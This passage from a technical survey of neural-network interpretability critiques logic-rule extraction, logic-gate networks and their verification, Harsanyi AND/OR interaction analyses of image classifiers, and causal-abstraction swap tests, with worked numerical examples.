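The researchers then fed the predicted bits into the fully binary network's own final layer:

| Dataset | Bits predicted correctly | Network's accuracy | Accuracy with predicted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.31% | 98.98% | 84.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.10% | 87.83% | 78.41% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 73.71% | 96.93% | 58.80% |

Always predicting each bit's more common value would be right about 61 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. The clauses mostly do better, but even on MNIST they get about 40 of the 256 bits wrong per picture on average.

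On CIFAR-10, Chan and colleagues predicted 71 per cent of the bits correctly for both networks, using eight bits per colour value. In a separate comparison of pixel encodings, they predicted 92 per cent correctly with one bit per colour value. They suggest that longer codes make the search harder, but this may not explain the whole difference, since four bits still gave over 91 per cent. They ran each configuration once, and they had to retrain the fully binary CIFAR-10 network after losing the original.

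The clauses go straight from pixels to the last hidden layer, so, like pedagogical rules, they are no evidence of part-whole structure.

### Exact descriptions that nobody can read

Petersen and colleagues' largest network is its own logical description, so the description's fidelity is 100 per cent by definition. But the network has 61 million gates, and looking at each for one second would take almost two years without a break.

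Length is only one reason a formula can be hard to understand. The formula for the two-by-two filter is easy to understand because its letters stand for neighbouring pixels, so a reader can recognise a bright area above a dark one. If the same formula appeared in the tenth layer, with a, b, c and d standing for four unnamed gates, it would be just as short and exact, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it until someone labelled the gates.

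*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes the decisions of logic-gate networks as directly interpretable. It deals with tabular data, where an input bit might mean "older than 40". In an image, a bit means that one colour at one pixel exceeds a threshold. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* uses 93 such bits per pixel, or 95,232 for a CIFAR-10 image. Earlier rules for MNIST were also hard to interpret. *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning*, a review of medical imaging, mentions a set in which every rule had 784 conditions, one for each pixel.

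Chan and colleagues, like Burkhardt's group, sum their clauses into a picture to make them readable. For a handwritten 0, the map of pixels that must be dark fills both the background and the hole in the middle. The picture shows which pixels matter, but it no longer shows which conditions must hold together, which was the reason for writing a logical formula.

### Proofs about unreadable formulas

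Burkhardt and colleagues concede that their formulas are too large for a person to read on real data, but argue that the formulas make formal verification possible in principle. In formal verification, a program proves that a property holds for every possible input, whereas a test set covers only a sample of inputs.

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) verify logic gate networks with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. They write two copies of a network as one formula, which also requires that the two inputs are similar, that the first copy is confident and that the two copies give different labels. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, no such pair of inputs exists. In one version, the inputs may differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity, so the proof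 guarantees a form of fairness.

The networks Kresse and colleagues used had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each and classified people from tables with 7 to 16 features, such as income or credit records. The solver handled most of these networks but did not finish within eight hours on most of the larger ones for the credit data. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image classification for later work. Their largest network has 900 gates, compared with 400,000 in the S network in the table above.

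Verification is hard in general, even for networks that compute exact logic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that verifying an ordinary network is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Deciding whether a gate network can ever output "true" is a hard problem of the same kind. Gates still have a practical advantage, because a SAT solver can work on them directly, without approximating any arithmetic.

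The symbols also limit verification, because someone has to state the property to be proved. "Changing three pixels never changes the label" is easy to state in terms of pixels, but "the network never outputs 'car' when the wheels are above the windows" is hard to state unless some symbol reliably stands for wheels. If extracted rules only approximate the network, as Burkhardt's and Chan's do, a proof about the rules does not guarantee anything about the network. Proofs about gate networks avoid this problem.

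### Ordinary networks

The chip that runs an ordinary network does its arithmetic with logic gates, so an exact logical description of a network such as InceptionV1 already exists. But a three-by-three filter that spans 256 maps of 32-bit numbers takes 73,728 bits as input at each position, so its truth table would have 2⁷³⁷²⁸ rows. The formulas in this section can be both exact and short only where each unit takes a few bits as input, and ordinary training does not limit a unit's input in this way.

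Some of the results also follow from the networks' design. Chan and colleagues found that reducing the last hidden layer to signs did not reduce accuracy in the fully binary network. This was inevitable because the network's final layer uses only the signs. In a network whose later layers use the size of each activation, the same step can change the label.

Making a network binary can change what it is able to do. Chan and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks have the same layout, but the one with graded activations was 91.06 per cent accurate and the fully binary one was 65.39 per cent accurate. Other binary networks are much more accurate than this one, so poor training may explain part of the gap.

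A gate network could in principle learn to imitate an ordinary neural network. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* explores this idea and reports no known earlier study of it. The copy would be exact logic, but because it would learn from the original's outputs, it need not follow the same steps.

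## AND and OR interactions between image regions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for logical rules in a trained network's response to a single image, without changing the network. The researchers divide the image into regions, hide the regions in every possible combination, and describe the resulting outputs as a sum of AND and OR effects. For example, a region with wheels and a region with windows might raise the score for "car" much more together than separately.

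### Outputs with some regions hidden

For any set S of image regions, the masked output v(S) is the network's output when the regions in S are visible and a fixed value, such as an average colour, replaces the others. This output is a single number, usually the log odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that label.

The AND interaction of the regions in S is

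I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of regions in S. This formula is also known as the Harsanyi dividend, from a 1963 paper on bargaining by John Harsanyi. Here it is for two regions with two different sets of outputs:

| Visible regions | Output, case 1 | Output, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
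| Wheels | 1 | 1 |
| Windows | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 1 |

In case 1, each region alone has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, and the joint effect is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. The three effects add up to 5, the output for the full image.

The masking test that Brendel and Bethge used on VGG-16 also measures the joint effect of a pair of regions. In case 1, hiding either region alone lowers the score by 4, and hiding both lowers it by 5. The joint effect is the sum of the separate drops minus the drop from hiding both, which is 4 + 4 − 5 = 3.

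In case 2, the formula gives AND effects of 1, 1 and −1. The −1 corrects for counting the same evidence twice. An OR effect applies once if at least one of its regions is visible, so a single OR effect of 1 reproduces all four outputs and replaces the three AND effects.

### Choosing between AND and OR

To use both kinds of effect, the researchers split each masked output into two parts:

v_and(S) = v(S)/2 + γ(S) and v_or(S) = v(S)/2 − γ(S).

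The AND effects are calculated from the first part and the OR effects from the second. A program adjusts the free numbers γ(S) to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. In case 2, using only AND effects gives a total of 3, an even split gives 2, and using only the OR effect gives 1, so the program uses only the OR effect.

This procedure doesn't always give a single answer. Case 1 has several equally good ones:

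| Wheels alone | Windows alone | Wheels AND windows | Wheels OR windows | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

All three rows reproduce the four outputs exactly, and nothing in the program favours one over the others. The joint effect could be anything from 3 to 4, and wheels may or may not have an effect of their own.

### Four networks and a thousand photographs

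In the August 2026 preprint *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou applied the method to VGG-16 and to ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. They also tested language models and PointNet, a network that classifies 3D point clouds.

The researchers masked regions in an early layer of the network. They divided that layer's maps into a five-by-five grid, with each block corresponding to a square of the photograph about 40 pixels wide, and picked the ten blocks with the highest average activation. They hid a block by replacing its activations with fixed values. Ten blocks can be visible or hidden in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which allows 2,048 AND and OR effects.

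Most of these effects were close to zero. The average number of sizeable effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models. The researchers then kept the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant, and compared the result with the network's output on every masked version. The fit had an average R² of 0.997 across the models.

This is a very close fit, and R² here measures variation among the masked versions of each image, so differences between images do not inflate it. But the researchers tested the effects on the same 1,024 outputs they had used to calculate them. The result shows that about 100 numbers can summarise 1,024, but it does not show that the effects predict anything new.

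The ten single-block effects may also account for much of the fit. Brendel and Bethge found that distant parts of an image contribute almost independently to VGG-16's score. If the ten blocks contributed fully independently, their single-block effects alone would give an R² of 1. Reporting R² for the single-block effects alone would show how much the AND and OR combinations add.

### Algebra and sparsity

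A perfect fit is guaranteed when the number of effects is not limited. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), an early paper from the group, proves that all the AND effects add up to the network's output. In this sum, every masked output except the one for the full image appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, and so cancels. The same argument works for any selection of visible regions, and would also work for an untrained network or for 1,024 numbers drawn at random.

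The evidence about trained networks therefore comes from sparsity, the finding that few effects are large. Even simple rules don't always have sparse effects. Suppose the output is 1 when at least five of ten regions are visible and 0 otherwise. This can be written in one line as an M-of-N rule, but with AND effects alone it takes 638 terms, one for every set of five or more regions. The effect of all ten together is −126.

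The alternating signs in the formula also amplify noise. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each masked output has independent noise with variance σ², the effect of k regions has noise with variance 2ᵏσ². With ten regions, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 32, so noise equal to 1 per cent of the total change in the score becomes an error in the ten-region effect equal to 32 per cent of that change.

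The group's fitting procedures therefore allow small mismatches. In the 2026 experiments, the logical model could miss each output by up to 2 per cent of the average difference between an input's score with all the chosen regions visible and its score with all of them hidden. This tolerance is a sensible way to keep noise out of the rules, but the number of large effects then depends partly on the tolerance and partly on the penalty that favours small totals.

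*Learning to Understand (2024)*, which calls the same formula the Möbius transform, assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few effects are nonzero. An algorithm can then look for those effects without testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs.

### Conditions for sparsity

The group has also tried to prove that trained networks must have sparse effects. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for this: no effect involves more than a certain number of regions, the average score rises as more regions become visible, and hiding regions does not lower the average score too sharply.

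The first condition already assumes part of the conclusion, because if no effect involves more than three of ten regions, at most 175 of the 1,023 possible AND effects can be nonzero. Ren, Gao and their co-authors defend the condition by arguing that a rule with 100 requirements, all of which must be met, would usually be an overfitted pattern that networks rarely learn.

The 2026 paper drops this condition and keeps two about v̄(k), the average output over all masked versions with exactly k visible regions:

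- **Monotonicity:** v̄(k) increases with k.
- **Smoothness:** the change from one step to the next is limited, so that |v̄(k + 2) − 2v̄(k + 1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n, where n is the number of regions and C is a constant.

The argument for sparsity depends on the total size of the effects. If the sizes add up to 1, for example, at most 50 effects can be larger than 0.02. The researchers use the averages v̄(k) to find a minimum total, M. The actual total can be larger because positive and negative effects can cancel in those averages, so the researchers divide M by η, which is close to 1 when little cancels and close to 0 when almost everything does. This limits the number of effects larger than ε to M/(ηε).

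The two conditions do not determine η. If 20 pairs of regions have an effect of 1 and another 20 have an effect of −1, they cancel in every average, so v̄(k) can satisfy both conditions however many such pairs there are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive η from theory. They measured a mean of 0.247 in the convolutional networks. With that value, M = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is about 200 effects out of 2,048. The proof therefore explains sparsity only when combined with a measurement of how much the effects cancel in the trained networks, and that amount of cancellation itself needs explaining.

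The researchers report that most inputs meet both conditions. For the convolutional networks, they checked this with 13 larger regions that covered the whole grid, because using all 25 blocks would have required more than 33 million masked versions per image.

### Changes during training

The order of an effect is the number of regions it involves. Ren, Zhang and their co-authors tracked effects of different orders while training AlexNet and VGG networks on several image datasets, with ten patches per image. Before training, medium-order effects dominated. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order effects shrank and low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks gradually acquired higher-order effects, starting at about the time the gap between their errors on training and test images began to widen. That gap is a sign of overfitting, which means learning details of the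 training images that do not carry over to new ones.

The initial pattern arises at least partly because there are more possible sets of middle size. Ten regions form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one, so random effects of similar size would have the largest total in the middle orders.

To explain the second phase, the researchers model training as a gradual reduction of noise in the network's weights. High-order effects are the most sensitive to noise, so they become learnable last. The model's curves closely match the measured ones. However, the model takes the fully trained network's effects as given, and the researchers chose the noise level at each stage to give the best fit, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

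Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, count an effect as generalisable if it appears often in both training and test images. They propose that generalisable effects are mostly of low order and become rarer as the order rises, while non-generalisable effects are mostly of medium order. In support, they report that when they added noise to the weights of trained networks or, in a separate test, made small adversarial changes to images, the new effects that appeared were mostly of medium order. They caution that this is a general trend and cannot be used to predict whether a particular effect will generalise.

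The 2026 paper tests this by training two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet. An effect counted as generalisable if it was large and had the same sign in both networks. Weighted by strength, more than 70 per cent of the first-order effects passed, compared with about 33 per cent of the sixth-order ones. Across all orders, 42.7 per cent of the positive effects and 31.6 per cent of the negative ones passed.

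First-order effects are the most widely shared, but each involves only one region, so the 70 per cent figure gives little support to the claim that networks share rules for combining regions. More than half of the total strength also came from effects found in only one of the two networks, although both had the same design and task.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, found that overfitting produced many high-order effects on only some of the training images, and that these effects largely cancelled one another. The affected images differed between networks with different early-layer weights, even when the networks performed similarly. The rules for one of these images may therefore depend on the network's initial random weights.

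### Effects that depend on the setup

The regions, the masking value and the form of the output all influence which effects appear. In the ImageNet experiments, the 15 blocks outside the chosen ten were always visible. Each measured effect is therefore a sum of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 effects of the full grid, one for each way of combining the measured regions with some, all or none of those 15 blocks. An apparent effect of the wheels alone could be "wheels AND car body", with the body in a block that the researchers never hid.

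The size of the regions also limits which interactions the method can find. If wheels and windows fall in the same block, the method cannot find an AND between them, because they are always visible or hidden together.

Changing the masking value can change an effect even when the network, image and regions stay the same. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, x × y, and both equal 1 in the image. If the masking value is 0, the output is 1 when both inputs are visible and 0 otherwise, so there is a single AND effect of 1. If the masking value is 0.5, the output is 0.25 when both are masked, 0.5 when only one is visible and 1 when both are visible. Each input then has an effect of 0.25 by itself, and the AND effect falls to 0.25.

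*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) reports that, in networks that classify graphs, masking nodes with ones instead of average values raised the standard deviation of the masked outputs from about 0.2 to about 6.5. An approximate method for finding pairwise effects also became less accurate, though the effects of single nodes remained easy to recover.

Using log odds can create an AND effect without any combination of features. Suppose a network has three labels and calculates each label's score by adding up evidence from separate regions. The score for "car" is always 0. One region lowers the score for "dog" from 3 to 0, and another lowers the score for "house" from 3 to 0. The log odds of "car" are then −log(e^dog + e^house), which gives:

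| Visible regions | Dog score | House score | Log odds of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | −3.69 |
| Either one | 0 or 3 | 3 or 0 | −3.05 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |

The joint effect is about 1.7, more than half of the total rise of 3. It appears because the network can assign the car a high probability only when both alternatives are unlikely. A BagNet, which averages scores from small patches, could therefore have AND effects between distant regions even though no unit combines them. These effects correctly describe the log odds but are not evidence of part-whole structure.

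### The dispute over symbolic concepts

The group describes these effects as symbolic concepts, primitives or patterns. Ren, Gao and their co-authors set aside questions from cognitive science and ask only whether a fairly small set of effects can account for the network's outputs. In this sense, a description is symbolic if it is sparse. Readers may also expect a symbol to keep its meaning from one image to the next. "Block 7 AND block 12" does not, because those blocks contain different things in different photographs.

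Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledge the main objection, which is that the effects could be "just a mathematical game", always adding up to the output without representing anything the network has learned. They therefore test whether the effects are sparse, whether they recur across images, whether they recur across networks, and whether the same effect consistently favours the same category. They report that networks passed these tests on most tasks, but also discuss cases where networks are unlikely to learn symbolic concepts, such as when they behave almost like linear models.

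Recurrence across images is better evidence than a close fit, because algebra does not guarantee that effects will recur. To test for recurrence, the researchers use regions that have the same meaning in every image. In the 2026 paper, people marked nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, in 50 photographs of faces with glasses. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to detect glasses. The 100 most common effects covered 83 per cent of the large effects in an average photograph.

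That suggests the network treats these faces in similar ways, but the figure needs a baseline. Nine parts allow only 81 effects of one or two parts: nine single effects, 36 ANDs and 36 ORs. If most large effects are low-order, a list of 100 could cover most of them even if the network used different ones on each face. People also named the parts, so the test does not show that the network divides faces into noses and eyes.

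Individual effects can be misleading even when they recur. In PointNet, Li and Zhang found that the combination of a motorbike's handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered the score for "motorbike". This probably doesn't mean that the network treats these parts together as evidence against a motorbike. A 2-of-3 rule can also produce a negative effect. If any two of wheels, windows and body are enough for an output of 1, the AND effects are 1 for each pair and −2 for all three. The −2 only corrects the total when all three parts are present, since the three pairs would otherwise add up to 3. Including OR effects doesn't solve this problem, because any combination of AND and OR effects that reproduces this rule must include a negative one.

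Sparsity also provides little evidence about how a network works internally. Ren, Gao and their co-authors attribute it to tasks that require steady performance on partly hidden inputs, rather than to the network's architecture, so a network that matches templates could have sparse effects too. Masking shows that a region affects the output, whereas the formulas of Mu and Andreas cannot show that a concept does. But masking does not identify which units compute the AND, which would require interventions inside the network.

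Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that the effects belong to the network as a whole and not to particular units. They see this as an advantage because they think the effects carry over between networks in a way that individual units do not. But they do not measure how well units carry over, and Olah and colleagues found similar curve units in several convolutional networks.

Ren, Zhang and their co-authors acknowledge a wider criticism of methods that explain a network after training: a simple model can match the network's outputs without using the same patterns to produce them. They respond with the proof that their effects match every masked output, and with the evidence for sparsity and recurrence. The proof cannot answer this criticism, because it too concerns only outputs. The discussion in the 2026 paper is more modest, describing AND and OR effects as one possible representation of a network's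 patterns and "not fully equivalent to the true function".

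## Tests of whether a network carries out a known two-step rule

To find out where a network combines features, researchers have to change its weights or activations and check what happens to the output. This works best on a task whose rule they already know, because they can then predict the effect of removing or altering each step.

### Removing one of two steps

Lepori and colleagues trained networks on three odd-one-out tasks, each of which combines two conditions. One is the task described earlier, in which one shape must lie inside another and touch it. The other two replace either "contact" or "inside" with a condition on the number of shapes in the picture. The network turns each of the four pictures into a list of 128 numbers and chooses the picture whose list is least like the other three.

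The researchers trained three ResNet-50s and three Wide ResNet-50s, which have wider layers, on each task. They also tried vision transformers, but left them out because none reached 90 per cent accuracy on any task.

To find a subnetwork for "inside", they froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. If three weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, the subnetwork has the weights 2, 0 and 0.5. Reversing the mask deletes the subnetwork and leaves 0, −1 and 0. During this training, the program multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes these numbers towards 0 or 1. A small penalty for every weight kept makes the subnetwork smaller.

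The researchers train the mask on pictures in which only "inside" matters. They then test the subnetwork on two sets of questions. In one set, the shapes in the odd picture touch but neither is inside the other, so the answer depends on "inside". In the other set, one shape is inside the other but doesn't touch it, so the answer depends on "contact". If the network has separate components, the subnetwork should do well on the "inside" questions and badly on the "contact" questions, and the network without the subnetwork should do the opposite. Random guessing gets 25 per cent right.

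### Masks on untrained networks

The subnetworks favoured their own condition in all 12 combinations of task, condition and architecture, but so did subnetworks found by training masks on ResNet-50s with random weights. On this test, the trained ResNet-50s did not differ significantly from the random ones for either condition in any of the three tasks. Choosing which of 20 million or more weights to keep is a way of training a network, so a subnetwork that can detect "inside" is weak evidence that the original network had a component for it.

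The deletions are more informative. In the random networks, deleting the subnetwork reduced accuracy to chance on both sets of questions. For the trained networks, the table gives the cases in which accuracy on the two sets differed significantly after the deletion (p < 0.05):

| Task | Condition deleted | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | no | no |
| Inside and contact | Contact | no | yes |
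| Inside and number | Inside | yes | no |
| Inside and number | Number | yes | no |
| Number and contact | Contact | yes | yes |
| Number and contact | Number | no | no |

Only five of the 12 cases pass. The three that pass for ResNet-50 also differ significantly from the random networks. The best evidence for subroutine structure comes from the ResNet-50s trained on "inside and number", where both deletions had selective effects. The other results don't show that the networks match templates, because three networks per case may be too few to detect a difference. One of the ResNet-50s for "inside and contact" was only 75.9 per cent accurate, although every network was above 99 per cent according to the paper's text.

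The procedure also favoured finding separate components. For each trained network and condition, the researchers tried 24 mask settings and chose the one that gave the largest difference on validation pictures after deletion. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of searching again, so the random networks had less chance of producing a difference.

Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 handles "contact" in a small, separate subnetwork and "number" more diffusely, but their weight counts don't fit this well. In two of the three networks trained on "number and contact", the masks for "contact" kept between 6 and 8.2 million weights, while those for "number" kept fewer than 700,000. Apparently, a component can be separable and still be far too large to write as a short rule.

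Pretraining ResNet-50 gave no clear benefit. The researchers used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. They took the pictures from their own three tasks, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining on a large collection of photographs. Pretraining did make separate components more consistent in BERT-Small, a language model that they tested on grammatical agreement.

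### Swapping activations between two pictures

Deleting a component can show that the network needs it for "inside", but not that the component carries the value "inside" or "not inside" to a later step. Causal abstraction can test whether it does. Researchers write the rule as a set of variables, match each variable with part of the network, and check whether changing a variable in the rule has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

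Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, applied this to pointer-value retrieval. Each picture is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to one of the others, which is the correct label. A pointer from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right.

For example, take these two pictures:

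| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Picture B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A with the top left from B | 6 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The researchers run the network on picture B and save the activations in the top-left quarter of a layer's maps. They then run it on picture A, replacing the same quarter with the saved activations. If that quarter encodes the pointer, the network should now follow a pointer of 6 and output the 8 in A's bottom-left corner. Neither picture's correct answer is 8, so the network can't pass the test by repeating either answer. Copying the bottom-left quarter instead should not change the output, because A's own pointer selects the top-right digit.

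The share of swaps after which the network gives the rule's output is called interchange intervention accuracy. A network can get every ordinary input right and still fall short on this measure. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes "a AND b" from two hidden values,

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b,

and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is correct for all four inputs, since only a = b = 1 gives a sum above 1, namely 1.05. Suppose we match h₁ with a and h₂ with b. Taking h₁ from the input (1, 0) and h₂ from the input (0, 1) should give "true", but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". It agrees with the rule on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, or 81.25 per cent, because each hidden value also depends slightly on the other input.

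### How often ResNet-18 followed the pointer rule

Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on grids in which some digits never appeared in certain positions. For example, the bottom-left digit was never 4, 5 or 6. They then tested it on the missing combinations, as in the grid experiments with colours and shapes.

The experiments compared ordinary training with several alternatives. Swap training performs swaps like the one above and trains the network to give the rule's output. It can also move a digit's activations to a different position, such as from the top right to the bottom left. Another method adds simple classifiers that must identify each digit from its own quarter. Cut-and-paste training swaps digits in the pictures instead of swapping their activations.

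| Training | Correct label, familiar | Correct label, new | Swaps that follow the rule, familiar | Swaps that follow the rule, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Digit classifiers | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Swaps within the same position | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Cut-and-paste pictures | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Swaps between positions | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
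| Swaps between positions, with digit classifiers | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

Many swaps should leave the output unchanged, because two of the three possible answers in a grid are always unselected. If each quarter is swapped equally often, a network that got every picture right but ignored all swaps would agree with the rule about 63 per cent of the time. The 88.8 per cent for ordinary training would then mean that the network followed the rule on at least about 70 per cent of the swaps that should have changed its answer.

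The network failed completely on the new combinations. In training, the label was never 4, 5 or 6 when the pointer selected the bottom left, and the network may have learned this as part of the task. Swaps between positions correct the problem partly by supplying the missing cases. For example, a swap can put the activations for a 5 in the bottom-left quarter, and the network is then trained to answer "5". The 93.93 per cent is therefore not compositional generalisation from the original training pictures alone.

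The swaps also happened very early in the network, after the first pooling step. Only one convolutional layer comes before this point in ResNet-18, so each position covers a small patch of the picture, and a swap there is close to cutting a digit out of one picture and pasting it into another. This would explain why the three networks that did well on new combinations had nearly the same accuracy with and without swaps. The results show that these networks apply the pointer rule to new grids and take each digit from its own quarter, but not that they have recognised the digits by that layer or that a later component uses the pointer to select one. Geiger and colleagues found that matching the rule's variables with later layers was ineffective.

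Swaps deeper in a network can show that it answers correctly without following the intended steps. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. After training on recombined sentences, BERT was highly accurate on the task but had very low agreement under swaps. Swap training brought both accuracy and agreement to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers matched the intermediate step with the sixth layer or a later one.

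A network can also contain the right value without using it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a simpler pointer task with three digits, in which a small pointer selects the left digit and a large one selects the right. In 10 of its 50 networks, the researchers trained one internal bit to encode the pointer's size but built the network so that the output does not depend on that bit and uses the pointer through a separate path. Changing the bit from "small" to "large" would reveal this, because under the rule the output should switch to the right digit, but the network's output would not change.

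### Mappings that make other rules fit

The result of a swap test depends on how the researcher matches the rule with the activations. The tiny AND network scored 81.25 per cent when h₁ stood for a and h₂ for b. But a weighted combination of the two recovers each input exactly:

a = (0.5h₁ − 0.05h₂)/0.2225 and b = (0.45h₂ − 0.05h₁)/0.2225.

If the researcher swaps these recovered values and converts the result back to h₁ and h₂, the same network passes every test. That seems reasonable, since the network carries both inputs in a slightly mixed form. But with enough freedom in how the values are recovered, a different rule fits just as well. For example, the rule "true if a equals b, and a is true" also computes AND, but its variables are "a equals b" and "a".

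| a, b | h₁, h₂ | "a equals b" | "a" | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.55 | true | true | true |
| 1, 0 | 0.45, 0.05 | false | true | false |
| 0, 1 | 0.05, 0.50 | false | false | false |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | true | false | false |

Suppose the researcher uses this table to convert between activations and variables. Taking "a equals b" from the input (0, 0) and "a" from the input (1, 0) makes both variables true. The table converts these values to the activations 0.50 and 0.55, and the network outputs "true", as the rule predicts. Every other swap also leads to one of the four rows, so this rule scores 100 per cent, even though the comparison of a with b is made in the table and not in any part of the network.

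Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. If the mapping can be any reversible function and a few conditions hold, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any network that solves it. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. ReLU and pooling discard information, so a convolutional network might not meet the first condition exactly. But it may come close on real pictures, since two different photographs will rarely produce identical activations.

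A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained mappings of increasing complexity. None of their networks was convolutional. One was a small fully connected network that had to decide whether two pairs of items had the same relation, with the items matching in both pairs or differing in both. With the most complex mappings, agreement under swaps exceeded 80 per cent even when this network had random weights. In untrained language models from the Pythia series, agreement reached 100 per cent for an algorithm that works out which of two people receives something in a sentence. The untrained models couldn't do this task, so the mapping must have supplied the algorithm.

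One of the three algorithms the researchers tried on the small network stayed near 50 per cent with every mapping. They attribute this to the limited capacity of the trained mappings, because the network's activations seemed to contain the necessary information.

### Several circuits in one small network

Rival explanations can pass these tests even without such complicated mappings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained fully connected networks to compute simple logical functions. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and test every possible circuit. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

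XOR can be written in several logical forms with different intermediate steps, such as "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)" and "(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in more than one place. When they started from the circuits instead, they found many that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found several consistent ways to label its units as logic gates.

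Lepori and colleagues' masks suggest a similar problem in a convolutional network, at least for the location of a step. In one ResNet-50 trained on "inside and number", they trained three masks for each condition and measured the overlap between the weights the masks kept, as intersection over union. For "inside", the overlap was at least 0.96 in every layer. For "number", it ranged from 0.13 to 0.52, so different masks for the same condition kept quite different weights. The overlap between the two conditions was lower, at 0.03 to 0.32, which supports the claim that the components are separate, although only the "inside" component has a well-defined location.

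### Simpler mappings and new inputs

One reply to these results is to restrict the mapping, for example to weighted sums of activations. The rule "a equals b, and a is true" then no longer fits the tiny network, because no weighted sum with a single threshold can compute whether a equals b. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, agreement with linear mappings rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's ability to do the task, while agreement with the most complex mapping was nearly 100 per cent throughout.

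Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. They concede that they can't justify this formally, and some networks represent some information nonlinearly. Even a linear mapping sometimes scored higher under swaps than the model did on the task, which suggests that the mapping too had learned part of the solution. Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of ResNet-18 by matching each digit with a fixed quarter of the feature maps in advance instead of training a mapping.

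Testing on new inputs gives a further check. The complex mappings for the language models worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from the mapping's training data, so new sentences with familiar names were too easy a test. The ordinary ResNet-18, a convolutional network, likewise followed the pointer rule on 88.8 per cent of swaps between familiar grids but on only 20.6 per cent of swaps between new ones. The hand-written curve circuit also matched InceptionV1 better on simple drawings than on pictures with colour and texture.

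Testing new inputs can't always decide between explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found match the network on all four and under every swap. The researchers suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it, in which case several explanations could be acceptable at once. Choosing a single explanation would require stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence for it.

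## How extracted rules and descriptive analyses compare

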